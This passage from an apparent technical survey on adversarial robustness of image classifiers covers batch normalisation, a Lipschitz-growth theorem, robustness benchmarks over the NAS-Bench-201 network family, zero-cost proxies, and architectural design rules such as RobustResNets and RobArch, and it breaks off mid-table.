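Weight decay reduced the damage but did not remove it. Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested that networks with batch normalisation could use less of other kinds of regularisation. On MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, a normalised network without weight decay had an accuracy of 8.6% under attack. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 raised this to 66.2%, and removing batch normalisation as well raised it to 87.9%. On clean images, that last network had an accuracy of 97.6%, compared with 98.2% for the normalised network without weight decay.

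Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance over all the channels of a single image, group normalisation over groups of channels, and instance normalisation over one channel at a time. None of them depends on the rest of the batch. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) reports that all three lower robust accuracy in ordinary training, as batch normalisation does. The paper attributes this to normalisation helping a network use more features of the image, including ones that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can easily change. If so, dependence on the batch can't be the whole cause.

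### Clean and attacked images in one batch

Adversarial training raises a different problem if the developer mixes clean and attacked images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, studied this problem with a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. They used a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, and trained against 30-step PGD. They tested with a 2,000-step targeted attack, which tries to make the network choose a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder for the attacker than causing any error at all, so the scores are not comparable with those from AutoAttack.

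Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images gave 20.9% robust accuracy. Removing the clean images, with no other change, raised it to 39.2%. Logit pairing, an older defence that trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images, reached only 23.0% with the clean images included.

Xie and Yuille suspected that clean and attacked images have different statistics inside the network, so that an average over both suits neither. To test this, they trained a network on both kinds but gave each its own batch normalisation layers, with all other weights shared. Robust accuracy rose to 38.3% when they used the layers for attacked images at test time. With the layers for clean images, the same network had a clean accuracy of 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinarily trained network. In the 20 channels they sampled, attacked images produced larger running means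 and variances than clean images.

The network cannot achieve both accuracy figures at once. Images reach a deployed system without a label marking them as clean or attacked, so its developer has to choose one set of layers for every image. The experiment shows why mixed training had failed, but it does not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

Later work also questions Xie and Yuille's explanation. Giving each kind of image its own layers separates γ and β as well as the means and variances. *Towards Understanding Dual BN in Hybrid Adversarial Training* reports that separating γ and β matters more than separating the means and variances, and that clean and attacked images differ less inside the network than the explanation suggests. The benefit of separate layers may therefore come mostly from a few extra trainable numbers that let the network behave in two ways.

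Batch normalisation behaves differently in training and at test time, which reduces robustness somewhat even when the network trains only on attacked images. When Xie and Yuille made the layer behave in training as it does at test time, robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2%. The opposite change, using the current batch's statistics at test time, also improved robustness in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020), but it makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch.

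### Training only the normalisation layers

The numbers γ and β are a tiny part of a network, but they can change its robustness. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and then adversarially trained only the batch normalisation layers. The networks became moderately robust. The same training on networks with random weights produced no meaningful robustness. Rescaling and shifting can therefore use features the network has already learned, but cannot replace them.

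In a related design, Zeise and Vlaar apply adversarial training or pre-training to only part of the network to see how different ways of optimising the batch normalisation layers affect robustness (*BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, 2025 workshop paper). In a post of the same title, Vlaar (2025) notes that these layers typically hold less than 0.2% of a model's trainable parameters, which would be fewer than 50,000 in a ResNet with 25 million.

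### Lipschitz growth with depth

A theorem in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) may explain why such small layers could matter so much. It concerns a very restricted network. The weight matrices are orthogonal, which means that they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, and the activations are linear, so they do nothing. Normalisation is therefore the only operation that could magnify a difference between two inputs.

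Let X be a square matrix with one row for each of k examples in a batch and one column for each of k units. Each layer multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix and then divides every column by its length. This is batch normalisation without the subtraction of the mean, up to a constant factor. If F is the network with m such layers, the theorem states that suitable orthogonal weights exist for every depth m such that

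Lipschitz constant of F ≥ C e^(am)

where C and a are positive numbers that do not depend on m. Multiplying together the largest stretch of each weight matrix, a common way to estimate a network's sensitivity, would give 1 at every depth.

The proof depends on rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix. Suppose k = 2 and the two columns of X have length 1 and are almost identical, with an inner product of 0.9999. Rotating the units by 45 degrees turns the columns into their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, with lengths 1.41 and 0.01. Normalisation brings both to length 1, which shrinks the sum slightly and magnifies the difference a hundredfold.

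Let Y be the nearest matrix to X whose columns are identical. Y has rank one and lies at a distance of 0.01 from X. The same rotation makes Y's second column zero, and normalisation leaves it at zero if the layer includes the usual small constant. The outputs for X and Y are a distance of 1 apart, so one layer has magnified the gap between them by a factor of 100.

For larger k, the proof spreads this process over many layers. It tracks isotropy, which is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of XᵀX divided by their ordinary mean. Isotropy is 1 when all directions are equally large and close to 0 when one is nearly missing. An earlier result shows that a random orthogonal matrix followed by normalisation raises isotropy, on average, by at least a certain factor until it approaches 1. At least one orthogonal matrix must raise isotropy by at least the average amount, so Soleymani and colleagues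 choose such a matrix at each layer.

The proof starts with a matrix whose smallest direction is exponentially small in m. After m layers, all its directions have a substantial size. A nearby matrix that lacks the smallest direction never gains it, because neither multiplying by an orthogonal matrix nor rescaling columns can increase rank. The final outputs therefore differ by at least a fixed amount although the inputs were exponentially close, and dividing the output distance by the input distance gives the exponential bound.

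The same pair yields an adversarial example. A linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the two outputs classifies the rank-deficient input with a fixed margin, but an exponentially small perturbation can still change the predicted class.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that bad weights and inputs exist, but not that training produces such weights. Soleymani and colleagues built pairs of inputs for networks of width two and confirmed that the distance between them grew exponentially with depth. But for random pairs of nearby inputs, the growth was almost flat, even at the 95th percentile. This is not reassuring in itself, because an attacker searches for the worst case. However, the researchers also chose the weights, while an attacker has to work with the weights that training produced.

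The guaranteed growth is also slow at practical depths. For width two, the constants in the proof give a lower bound of at most about 0.71 × (16/15)ᵐ, which is 18 for 50 layers and about 450 for 100. Without the constant c, however, even a single layer can magnify a gap without limit. In the example above, reducing the gap between X and Y from 0.01 to 0.0001 would make one layer magnify it 10,000 times. In practice, c limits the magnification by one layer to 1/√c when γ = 1. With c = 0.001, a value that Galloway and colleagues used in one experiment, the limit is about 32, so ten layers could in principle reach 10¹⁵. Soleymani and colleagues remark that their result keeps the same general form when the layer includes c.

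Soleymani and colleagues also extend the theorem to layers that subtract the mean, to wider networks and to ReLU. The ReLU version adds 2 to every normalised value, which makes all the values positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the network is still linear between normalisations. These extensions bring the formula closer to real layers, but they still treat the whole batch as the input, so the perturbation can change every example and the layer recomputes its statistics afterwards. The analysis does not cover the usual situation at test time, in which the statistics are fixed and the attacker changes one image.

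Fixing the statistics would not necessarily remove the problem. If the network stores the column lengths it computed for X and then processes examples one at a time, its layers together amount to multiplication by a single matrix. That matrix still turns X, which has one tiny direction, into an output with no small directions, so it must stretch some input by the same exponential factor. In the two-column example, dividing by the stored length of 0.01 still magnifies a change in the difference between the units a hundredfold.

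This would matter for a real network if some combination of its units hardly varied in the training data and an attacker could change that combination. The theorem does not show whether the stored statistics of trained networks have this property, or how much it magnifies attacks.

### The tests on images

Soleymani and colleagues looked for the effect in real images by treating each one as a matrix of pixels. Images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 are close to low rank, because a few directions contain most of their variation. The theory suggests that noise that adds new directions should do more harm than noise that only changes the strength of existing ones.

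The researchers compared four kinds of noise with the same total energy. The first changed every pixel independently. The second changed only the singular values, which give the strength of each direction already present in the image. The third added the same random pattern to every row, and the fourth added the same random pattern to every column. They tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a pretrained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, all with batch normalisation.

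On all three datasets, the networks tolerated changes to the singular values best. Independent pixel noise and the row and column patterns lowered accuracy and confidence sooner. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers also trained matching networks without batch normalisation. The networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate at low noise levels and then failed abruptly, while those without it declined more gradually. This difference was clearest on MNIST.

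These tests are only loosely linked to the theorem. The theorem concerns the rank of a batch, with one row per example, whereas the tests vary the rank of a single image, whose rows a convolutional network doesn't treat as separate examples. The row and column patterns did more damage than changes to the singular values, although they often left the measured rank of the images unchanged or lowered it. These patterns can still introduce a direction that the image lacked, but an increase in rank alone doesn't explain the results. All four kinds of noise were random, so the tests don't measure how the networks would perform against PGD or AutoAttack.

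### Removing or replacing the layer

Removing batch normalisation does not reliably make an ordinarily trained network robust. Even without most of its normalisation layers, Galloway and colleagues' WideResNet classified only 20.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when attacked at a quarter of the standard budget. Switching to layer, group or instance normalisation is no safer in ordinary training, as there is evidence that they all increase vulnerability.

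Removing batch normalisation can also make a network hard to train. With a standard initialisation, the deepest VGG that Galloway and colleagues could train on CIFAR-10 without it had 13 layers, and even at that depth training failed for one of the ten random seeds. On SVHN, their first attempts to train networks deeper than 8 layers without it failed.

The case for changing batch normalisation is stronger when adversarial training mixes clean and attacked images. Xie and Yuille lost robustness by mixing them, but recovered almost all of it by using separate batch normalisation layers for the two kinds. They also propose group normalisation as an alternative because it never averages over different images. In 2022, Haotao Wang and colleagues removed every batch normalisation layer, using a network designed to train without normalisation. The main benefit was that the network kept its clean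 accuracy. After adversarial training, their ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 74.06% on ImageNet, only 2 points below ordinary training. Vlaar cites this work as a reason to study the role of batch normalisation.

A developer who trains only on adversarial images has less reason to remove batch normalisation. Xie and Yuille got their best results by training this way with the layer in place, and the model that leads RobustBench is a WideResNet, which includes the layer by default. Making the layer behave the same way in training and testing is a smaller change to try before removing it.

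## Measuring every small change in one family of networks

Published networks usually change in several ways from one version to the next, so comparing two versions shows which is easier to attack but rarely why. To isolate the effect of a single part, researchers have tested every network in a small family whose members can differ by as little as one operation. Their data also show how well clean accuracy, size or a quick measurement on an untrained network predicts robustness.

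### Updates to published models

Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, attacked fourteen publicly available ImageNet models with the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that changes the predicted label. They used 1,000 test images that all fourteen models classified correctly, so lower accuracy on clean images could not worsen a model's score. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that succeeded, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

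Eight of the models were VGG networks, in four closely matched pairs with and without batch normalisation. In the 11-layer pair, for example, batch normalisation adds only 5,504 parameters to about 133 million. Batch normalisation raised the attacks' success rate by 3.93 points for the fast gradient sign method, 0.63 for PGD and 1.80 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Galloway and colleagues had found a larger effect in the same direction. Juraev and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible cause, but that would normally make gradient-based attacks succeed less often.

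The other six models differ in much more than one layer type. The success rates below are averages over the attacks.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Layers | Activation function | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 27.2 | 48 | ReLU | 73.33 |
| Inception V4 | 42.7 | 49 | ReLU | 48.57 |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 55.8 | 164 | ReLU | 40.23 |
| MobileNet V2 | 3.5 | 53 | ReLU | 97.63 |
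| MobileNet V3 (small) | 2.5 | 65 | Hard-swish | 92.27 |
| MobileNet V3 (large) | 5.5 | 157 | Hard-swish | 91.10 |

Juraev and colleagues credit the newer MobileNets' robustness to hard-swish, improved batch normalisation and squeeze-and-excitation modules, which strengthen some channels and weaken others depending on the image. No experiment changed just one of these features. The small MobileNet V3 has fewer parameters than MobileNet V2, so greater size can't explain its lower success rate, but any of the other differences could. Inception ResNet V2 has residual connections that Inception V3 lacks, but it is also twice as large and more than three times as deep.

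Juraev and colleagues also treat a longer attack time as a sign of robustness. Attacking Inception ResNet V2 took 3.50 seconds on average, compared with 1.91 for Inception V3. But every step of a gradient-based attack runs the network forwards and backwards, which takes longer in a larger network whether or not it is robust.

### The NAS-Bench-201 family

In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) built a family of networks for research on neural architecture search, which uses software to choose a network's design. The networks differ only in the design of their cell, which is repeated five times in each of three stages. The number of channels rises from 16 to 32 to 64 across the stages, and a fixed residual block between stages halves the height and width of the image.

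A cell has four nodes, here called input, A, B and output. Each node sends its values to every later node, which makes six connections, or edges:

| Edge | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | A |
| 2 | Input | B |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | Input | Output |
| 5 | A | Output |
| 6 | B | Output |

Every edge carries one of five operations. A 3×3 convolution computes each new value from a patch of 3 by 3 positions in all channels, and a 1×1 convolution uses a single position in all channels. Both come with ReLU and batch normalisation. Average pooling replaces each value with the mean of the 3×3 patch around it. A skip connection copies its input unchanged, and "zeroize" removes the edge. Each node adds up the outputs of its incoming edges.

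Five choices on six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but some are duplicates. If edge 1 is a skip connection, for example, node A is a copy of the input, so swapping the operations on edges 2 and 3 changes nothing. Without duplicates, 6,466 cells remain. Dong and Yang trained each network for 200 epochs with the same settings, including a weight decay of 0.0005. Each network repeats its cell 15 times, so changing one edge of the cell changes the network in 15 places.

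### Attacking all 6,466 networks

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 19,398 of the trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes and 16 × 16-pixel images. They used the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Square Attack and APGD, the version of PGD with adaptive step sizes that AutoAttack includes. The budgets ranged from 0.1/255 to 8/255, with an extra test of the fast gradient sign method at 255/255. For the two CIFAR datasets, they also measured accuracy under 15 common corruptions, such as blur, noise, fog and low contrast, each at five levels of severity.

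Larger networks were generally more robust, but networks of the same size also differed widely. Jung and colleagues looked at the 408 networks with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, which all have the same number of parameters. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all attacks and budgets, ranged from 21% to 40% among them. This average includes very small budgets and is a poor guide to robustness at 8/255, where networks without adversarial training usually fail.

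The 20 most robust of these 408 networks had no convolution on edges 2 and 4, and most had a convolution on edge 1 followed by another on edge 3 or 5. Jung and colleagues suggest that stacking convolutions helps, and that a lone convolution from input to output makes the cell more sensitive. A skip connection on edge 4 seemed harmless.

Networks with the same number of parameters can still differ in clean accuracy. Comparing two searches shows how much robustness varies when clean accuracy is similar. Local search repeatedly changes one operation and keeps changes that improve the score. Jung and colleagues ran it 100 times with clean accuracy as the score and 100 times with accuracy under the fast gradient sign method. The table gives average results on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 1/255. The last row gives the highest value in the whole family for each column, so its values may come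 from different networks.

| Networks | Clean (%) | Fast gradient sign (%) | PGD (%) | APGD (%) | Square Attack (%) | Corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found using clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 | 56.90 |
| Found using fast gradient sign | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 | 56.57 |
| Best in the family | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 | 58.55 |

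The second search lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy and gained 7.1 points under PGD. It came within 0.2 points of the best possible result for the attack it used, but was 31 points below the best for APGD. A developer who chose a network by its resistance to one attack would therefore learn little about its resistance to a stronger one. However, the network with the best APGD result may have much lower clean accuracy, so it is not necessarily a better choice overall.

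### Changing one operation

Having tested the whole family, Jung and colleagues could compare a single network with all its neighbours, the networks that differ from it in exactly one operation. They chose the network with the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It has six edges with four alternative operations each, which allows 24 such edits, though some may produce duplicate networks.

Several edits improved average accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy. Some of these edits added parameters, which fits the general pattern. But replacing the 3×3 convolution on edge 3 with average pooling also improved average accuracy under attack, even though it removed parameters. In the first stage alone, that convolution has 3 × 3 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 weights in every cell, while pooling has none.

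The linear model suggests a possible reason. If each value entering the pooling operation changes by at most ε, each average also changes by at most ε. If the changes alternate between +ε and −ε in a chessboard pattern, the average over nine positions changes by only ε/9. A convolution multiplies the changes by its trained weights, so a well-chosen perturbation can grow in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Jung and colleagues did not test this explanation. The edit also removes a ReLU and a batch normalisation layer, either of which could matter.

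On corruptions, by contrast, every edit made on its own lowered average accuracy. Yet the network with the best accuracy on corruptions, out of all 6,466 in the family, is only two edits away. One edit removes the 3×3 convolution on edge 2, and the other replaces the 1×1 convolution on edge 5 with a 3×3 one. A developer who tried these edits one at a time would have rejected both.

The smaller differences are less certain because Jung and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each network. Training the same design with another random seed would give slightly different results. The network with the highest clean accuracy out of thousands probably benefited from a lucky run, which would make its neighbours look worse by comparison.

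### The same networks with adversarial training

Developers who need robustness normally use adversarial training, so a ranking of ordinarily trained networks may not help them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, therefore retrained all 6,466 networks using 7 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. Training on the same three datasets, with three random seeds each, took about 107,000 GPU hours. The survey *HERCULES* (2026) describes the result, NAS-RobBench-201, as a common framework for evaluating future work on robust architectures.

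Architecture still made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method ranged from about 40% to 70%, presumably at the smaller of the two budgets tested, 3/255. The network with the highest average robust accuracy had 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Nearly all the ten best designs had similar cells, with 3×3 convolutions on most edges and a skip connection on edge 4. This agrees with Jung and colleagues, who found that a convolution on edge 4 is a poor choice.

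Removing edges had little effect at first. Wu and colleagues grouped the networks by how many edges they had removed and took the most robust one from each group. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 48.3% with no edges removed, 48.0% with one, 47.1% with two, 44.4% with three and 31.9% with four. The network with four edges removed was slightly less accurate against Square Attack (44.3%) than against PGD (45.3%) at 3/255, a possible sign of mild gradient masking. The other four networks showed no such sign.

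All these networks were trained for only 50 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0001, the value that gave the least robustness of the three that Pang and colleagues compared on a WideResNet. Using the same settings for every network makes the designs easier to compare, but it may favour designs that suit those settings.

### How well rankings carry over

Wu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare their rankings with those from ordinary training. The correlation is 1 when two measurements put the networks in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. All the attacks in the table use a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

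| First measurement | Second measurement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | PGD accuracy, ordinary training | 0.322 |
| Fast gradient sign, ordinary training | PGD accuracy, ordinary training | 0.487 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | PGD accuracy, adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Fast gradient sign, adversarial training | PGD accuracy, adversarial training | 0.998 |
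| PGD accuracy, ordinary training | PGD accuracy, adversarial training | 0.382 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | PGD accuracy, adversarial training | 0.970 |

The last two rows are the most useful to a developer choosing a design for adversarial training. The accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under PGD is a poor predictor of how their designs perform after adversarial training, with a correlation of 0.382. Their clean accuracy, which can be measured without an attack, is a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.970.

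The low figures are probably due largely to the perturbation budget. At 8/255, PGD leaves ordinarily trained networks with so little accuracy that their ranking depends on tiny differences. Useless networks can even rank above accurate ones. If a cell has no path from input to output, the network gives every image the same label. It therefore classifies 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any attack, whereas a network that is accurate on clean images may score close to zero.

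The high figures also need qualification because the family contains many poor networks, which almost any measurement would rank below the good ones. Wu and colleagues found that clean and robust rankings disagreed more near the top. Even there, selecting networks by clean accuracy reduced robust accuracy only slightly. Local search limited to 150 networks reached an average PGD accuracy of 47.8% when it used adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy and 48.1% when it used their PGD accuracy.

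Rankings carry over between datasets in the same uneven way. Jung and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, the correlation between datasets was positive for the fast gradient sign method but near or below zero for attacks with many steps. With adversarial training, the order was similar on all three datasets, which suggests that a developer could choose a design on a small dataset and use it on a larger one.

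Robustness to corruptions was also easier to predict among adversarially trained networks. Jung and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks' rankings on different corruptions were mostly unrelated. Among adversarially trained networks, PGD accuracy at 3/255 had a correlation of at least 0.916 with accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions at the highest severity. The exception was contrast, with a correlation of −0.555, where the networks no longer performed at all well.

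### Forecasting robustness from an untrained network

Clean accuracy is a useful forecast only after a network has been trained. A zero-cost proxy is a number computed from an untrained network to predict its accuracy after training. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that this often takes less than five seconds. Some proxies count parameters. Others, such as jacov, measure how differently the network's output responds to changes in different images, and snip estimates how much the loss would change if individual weights were removed.

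Proxies can forecast clean accuracy fairly well. On CIFAR-10 in this family, *ZAPS* (2026) reports Spearman correlations between −0.27 and 0.78 for 13 proxies, and *InTrain* (2026) reports 0.857 for a new proxy. In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) tested whether proxies also forecast robustness, using 15 of them and the data on ordinarily trained networks. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the networks and tested it on the rest.

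Their measure is R², the share of the variation between networks that the forecast explains. An R² of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecast is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it is worse. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255 for forecasts that use all 15 proxies and for forecasts that use only the one that mattered most in the full forecast.

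| Accuracy to forecast | R², all proxies | R², most important proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 (jacov) |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.88 | 0.41 (snip) |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 (jacov) |
| APGD | 0.66 | 0.002 (jacov) |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 (snip) |

Lukasik and colleagues conclude that one proxy is enough to predict clean accuracy but that predicting robustness requires several. The difference is clear on CIFAR-10 but less so on the reduced ImageNet, where jacov alone reached 0.61 for clean accuracy and 0.64 for APGD. The random forest that made the combined forecast learned from about 5,170 networks that others had already trained and attacked, which a developer with a new family of designs would not have.

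Jung and colleagues tested two measures that should be more closely related to robustness: the size of the Jacobian and the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input. They computed each on untrained and trained networks. Both tracked robustness to the fast gradient sign method and to other attacks with small budgets, but the relationship broke down as the budget grew, especially for APGD. Input-gradient penalties have the same limitation.

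For adversarially trained networks, proxies could at least avoid bad designs. Wu and colleagues chose a network from the family with each of four methods that need no training. Three of the chosen networks had a PGD accuracy of 47.1% or 47.2% at 8/255, one percentage point below the most robust network and about the same as the best of 150 trained networks picked by random search. The fourth reached only 37.9%, and AdvRush, a search method designed to find robust networks, reached 33.0%.

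Newer proxies are designed to estimate robustness directly. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that needs no training, and reports that it correlates with adversarial robustness more strongly than the leading earlier proxies. *TRNAS* proposes another, the R-Score. A good correlation within NAS-Bench-201 would not show that these proxies work elsewhere, because all its networks are small convolutional ones with the same skeleton. *Neural Architecture Search* warns that proxies may be unreliable in larger families of designs.

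## Design rules for robust image classifiers

Researchers can test every member of a family of small networks, but not every possible version of a large one. In three studies published between 2021 and 2023, they instead varied one part of a large network at a time, trained each version adversarially and turned the results into rules for building a more robust network. All three studies conclude that the last part of the network should be small. Their findings on activation functions and squeeze-and-excitation modules differ, probably in part because the networks were trained differently.

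### A smaller last stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hanxun Huang, Yisen Wang and colleagues started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five residual blocks each. From one stage to the next, the height and width of the feature maps halve and the number of channels doubles, from 160 to 320 to 640. The last stage therefore contains about three quarters of the network's 46 million parameters.

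One study trained networks with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of three stages, 125 combinations in all, on CIFAR-10 using PGD adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among those with about 20 million, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack varied by about 6 percentage points. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th.

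Narrowing the last stage worked slightly better than shortening it. With a width factor of 4 instead of 10 in that stage, the network was about as robust as the best of the 125 and had 17 million parameters instead of 22 million. Narrowing or shortening either earlier stage reduced robustness, and so did removing the last stage. Combining the best depths with the best widths brought no further gain.

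The resulting rule is to scale the width factors of the three stages together, in the ratio 10:10:4. Doubling these factors gives WRN-34-R, which has 68 million parameters. The table compares it with an evenly wide network of about the same size, using the best epoch of each run. MART is a form of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, even widths (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, WRN-34-R (%) |
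|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.18 | 50.03 |
| TRADES | 51.83 | 53.46 |
| MART | 51.21 | 52.48 |
| With 500,000 extra images | 60.96 | 61.56 |

These gains are modest, and the smallest came with extra data. The rule is more useful for saving computation. Scaled down to 4.3 million parameters, the same design had a robust accuracy of 54.07% under PGD, only 1.3 points below the 68-million-parameter version.

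Hanxun Huang and colleagues explain the rule through the Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network with random weights, they prove that its expected value is at most the product, over all layers j, of

(√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) σⱼ

where hⱼ is the number of units in layer j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. With 100 units in every layer, each factor is 20σ, and with 400 units it is 40σ. Wider layers therefore raise the bound if σ stays the same, but training can change σ, and the formula gives no reason to treat the last stage differently from the others.

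One study measured how far an attack moved each block's output, relative to the size of the perturbation. Narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive, but not the network as a whole. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but did not improve its robust accuracy. Only narrowing the last stage did both, possibly because it is closest to the output.

### RobustResNets

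In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Shihua Huang, Zhichao Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and studied both block design and the size of each stage. By default, they used TRADES with β = 6 and a weight decay of 0.0002.

The standard WideResNet block has two 3×3 convolutions. A bottleneck block first reduces the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution, then applies a 3×3 convolution and expands the channels again. Shihua Huang and colleagues started with this block and added other features one at a time, keeping the network at 262 to 270 million parameters. The table shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

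| Block | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.78 | 29.76 |
| Bottleneck | 57.49 | 32.08 |
| + parallel convolutions | 57.50 | 31.63 |
| + hierarchical convolutions | 59.48 | 33.46 |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | 60.48 | 33.88 |

Splitting the 3×3 convolution into parallel ones left accuracy almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and reduced it slightly on CIFAR-100. Hierarchical convolutions, which feed the output of one group of channels into the next, raised accuracy by about 2 points on both datasets. The plain bottleneck block was better than the standard one only in large networks.

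A squeeze-and-excitation module rescales each channel by a factor between 0 and 1. Every ordinary version the researchers tried reduced robustness, perhaps because it suppressed or amplified some channels too strongly. They then added a skip connection around the module, which adds the original channel to the rescaled one. Each channel is therefore multiplied by a number between 1 and 2, so the module can no longer switch a channel off. This modified version improved robustness.

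To study the stages, they trained networks with 343 combinations of depth and 512 combinations of width. The best networks had blocks in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 and width factors in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1. They then varied the balance between depth and width at a fixed amount of computation, measuring it by

r = D / (D + W)

where D is the total number of blocks and W is the sum of the three width factors. Robust accuracy rose until r reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. A WideResNet-70-16 has 33 blocks and width factors adding up to 48, so r is 0.41. The smallest network built by the rule has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with width factors of 5, 7 and 3, so r is 35/50, or 0.7. It was more robust than the WideResNet-70-16, with one fourteenth of the parameters. The number 0.7 depends on the units, however. Counting layers instead of blocks would change it, so a developer can't apply it unchanged to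 another type of network.

RobustResNets combine the new block with these proportions. The table compares each with a WideResNet that needs about the same computation, both trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

| WideResNet | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | RobustResNet | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-10 | 36.5 | 51.66 | A1 | 19.2 | 54.42 |
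| 34-12 | 66.5 | 51.97 | A2 | 39.0 | 55.49 |
| 46-14 | 128 | 52.63 | A3 | 75.9 | 55.84 |
| 70-16 | 267 | 52.80 | A4 | 147 | 56.29 |

The gains are 2.8 to 3.5 points, and clean accuracy rose too, but the WideResNets could have done better with other settings. With a weight decay of 0.0005, Pang and colleagues reached about 53.8% with TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10, higher than any WideResNet in this table. The fixed β of 6 may also exaggerate the benefit of deep, narrow designs, because wide networks need a stronger penalty. But it can't explain the whole lead, because RobustResNets were also about 5 points ahead of WideResNets under 20 steps of PGD after plain PGD training, which has no β.

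### From ResNet-50 to RobArch

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for design rules on ImageNet. They kept each network close to ResNet-50's 26 million parameters, so that a change could not improve robustness just by making the network larger. They trained over 150 models. For the comparisons, they used a fast training method that takes a single gradient-sign step per image and lasts 15 epochs. The table shows the changes they kept, with accuracy under 10 steps of PGD at 4/255.

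| Cumulative change | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.09 | 30.43 |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 57.35 | 33.33 |
| Convolutions split into two groups | 57.98 | 33.94 |
| Wider first layer, later downsampling | 57.82 | 34.86 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 60.57 | 36.61 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 62.04 | 39.48 |
| No first batch normalisation layer in each block | 62.27 | 39.88 |

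Together, the changes raised robust accuracy by 9.45 points, with the largest gains from depth and SiLU. Because the parameter count was limited, the network became narrower as it became deeper.

Changes that helped individually did not always help when combined. Three adjustments to channel width each improved the original ResNet-50, to between 31.26% and 32.09%, but together they gave only 31.04%. Using SiLU inside the squeeze-and-excitation module helped on its own, but reduced robust accuracy from 39.48% to 38.24% when the rest of the block already used SiLU. The exhaustive data on small networks had shown similar interactions between single edits.

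Peng and colleagues then retrained the finished network with full adversarial training. It reached 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack and 70.17% on clean images, compared with 34.96% and 63.87% for a ResNet-50 trained with the same settings. Versions with 46 and 104 million parameters reached 46.26% and 48.94% under AutoAttack. Adding depth helped most when scaling to 46 million parameters, and adding width helped most when scaling to 104 million.

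### Where the rules agree and conflict

| | Hanxun Huang and colleagues | Shihua Huang and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training method | PGD | TRADES | One gradient-sign step |
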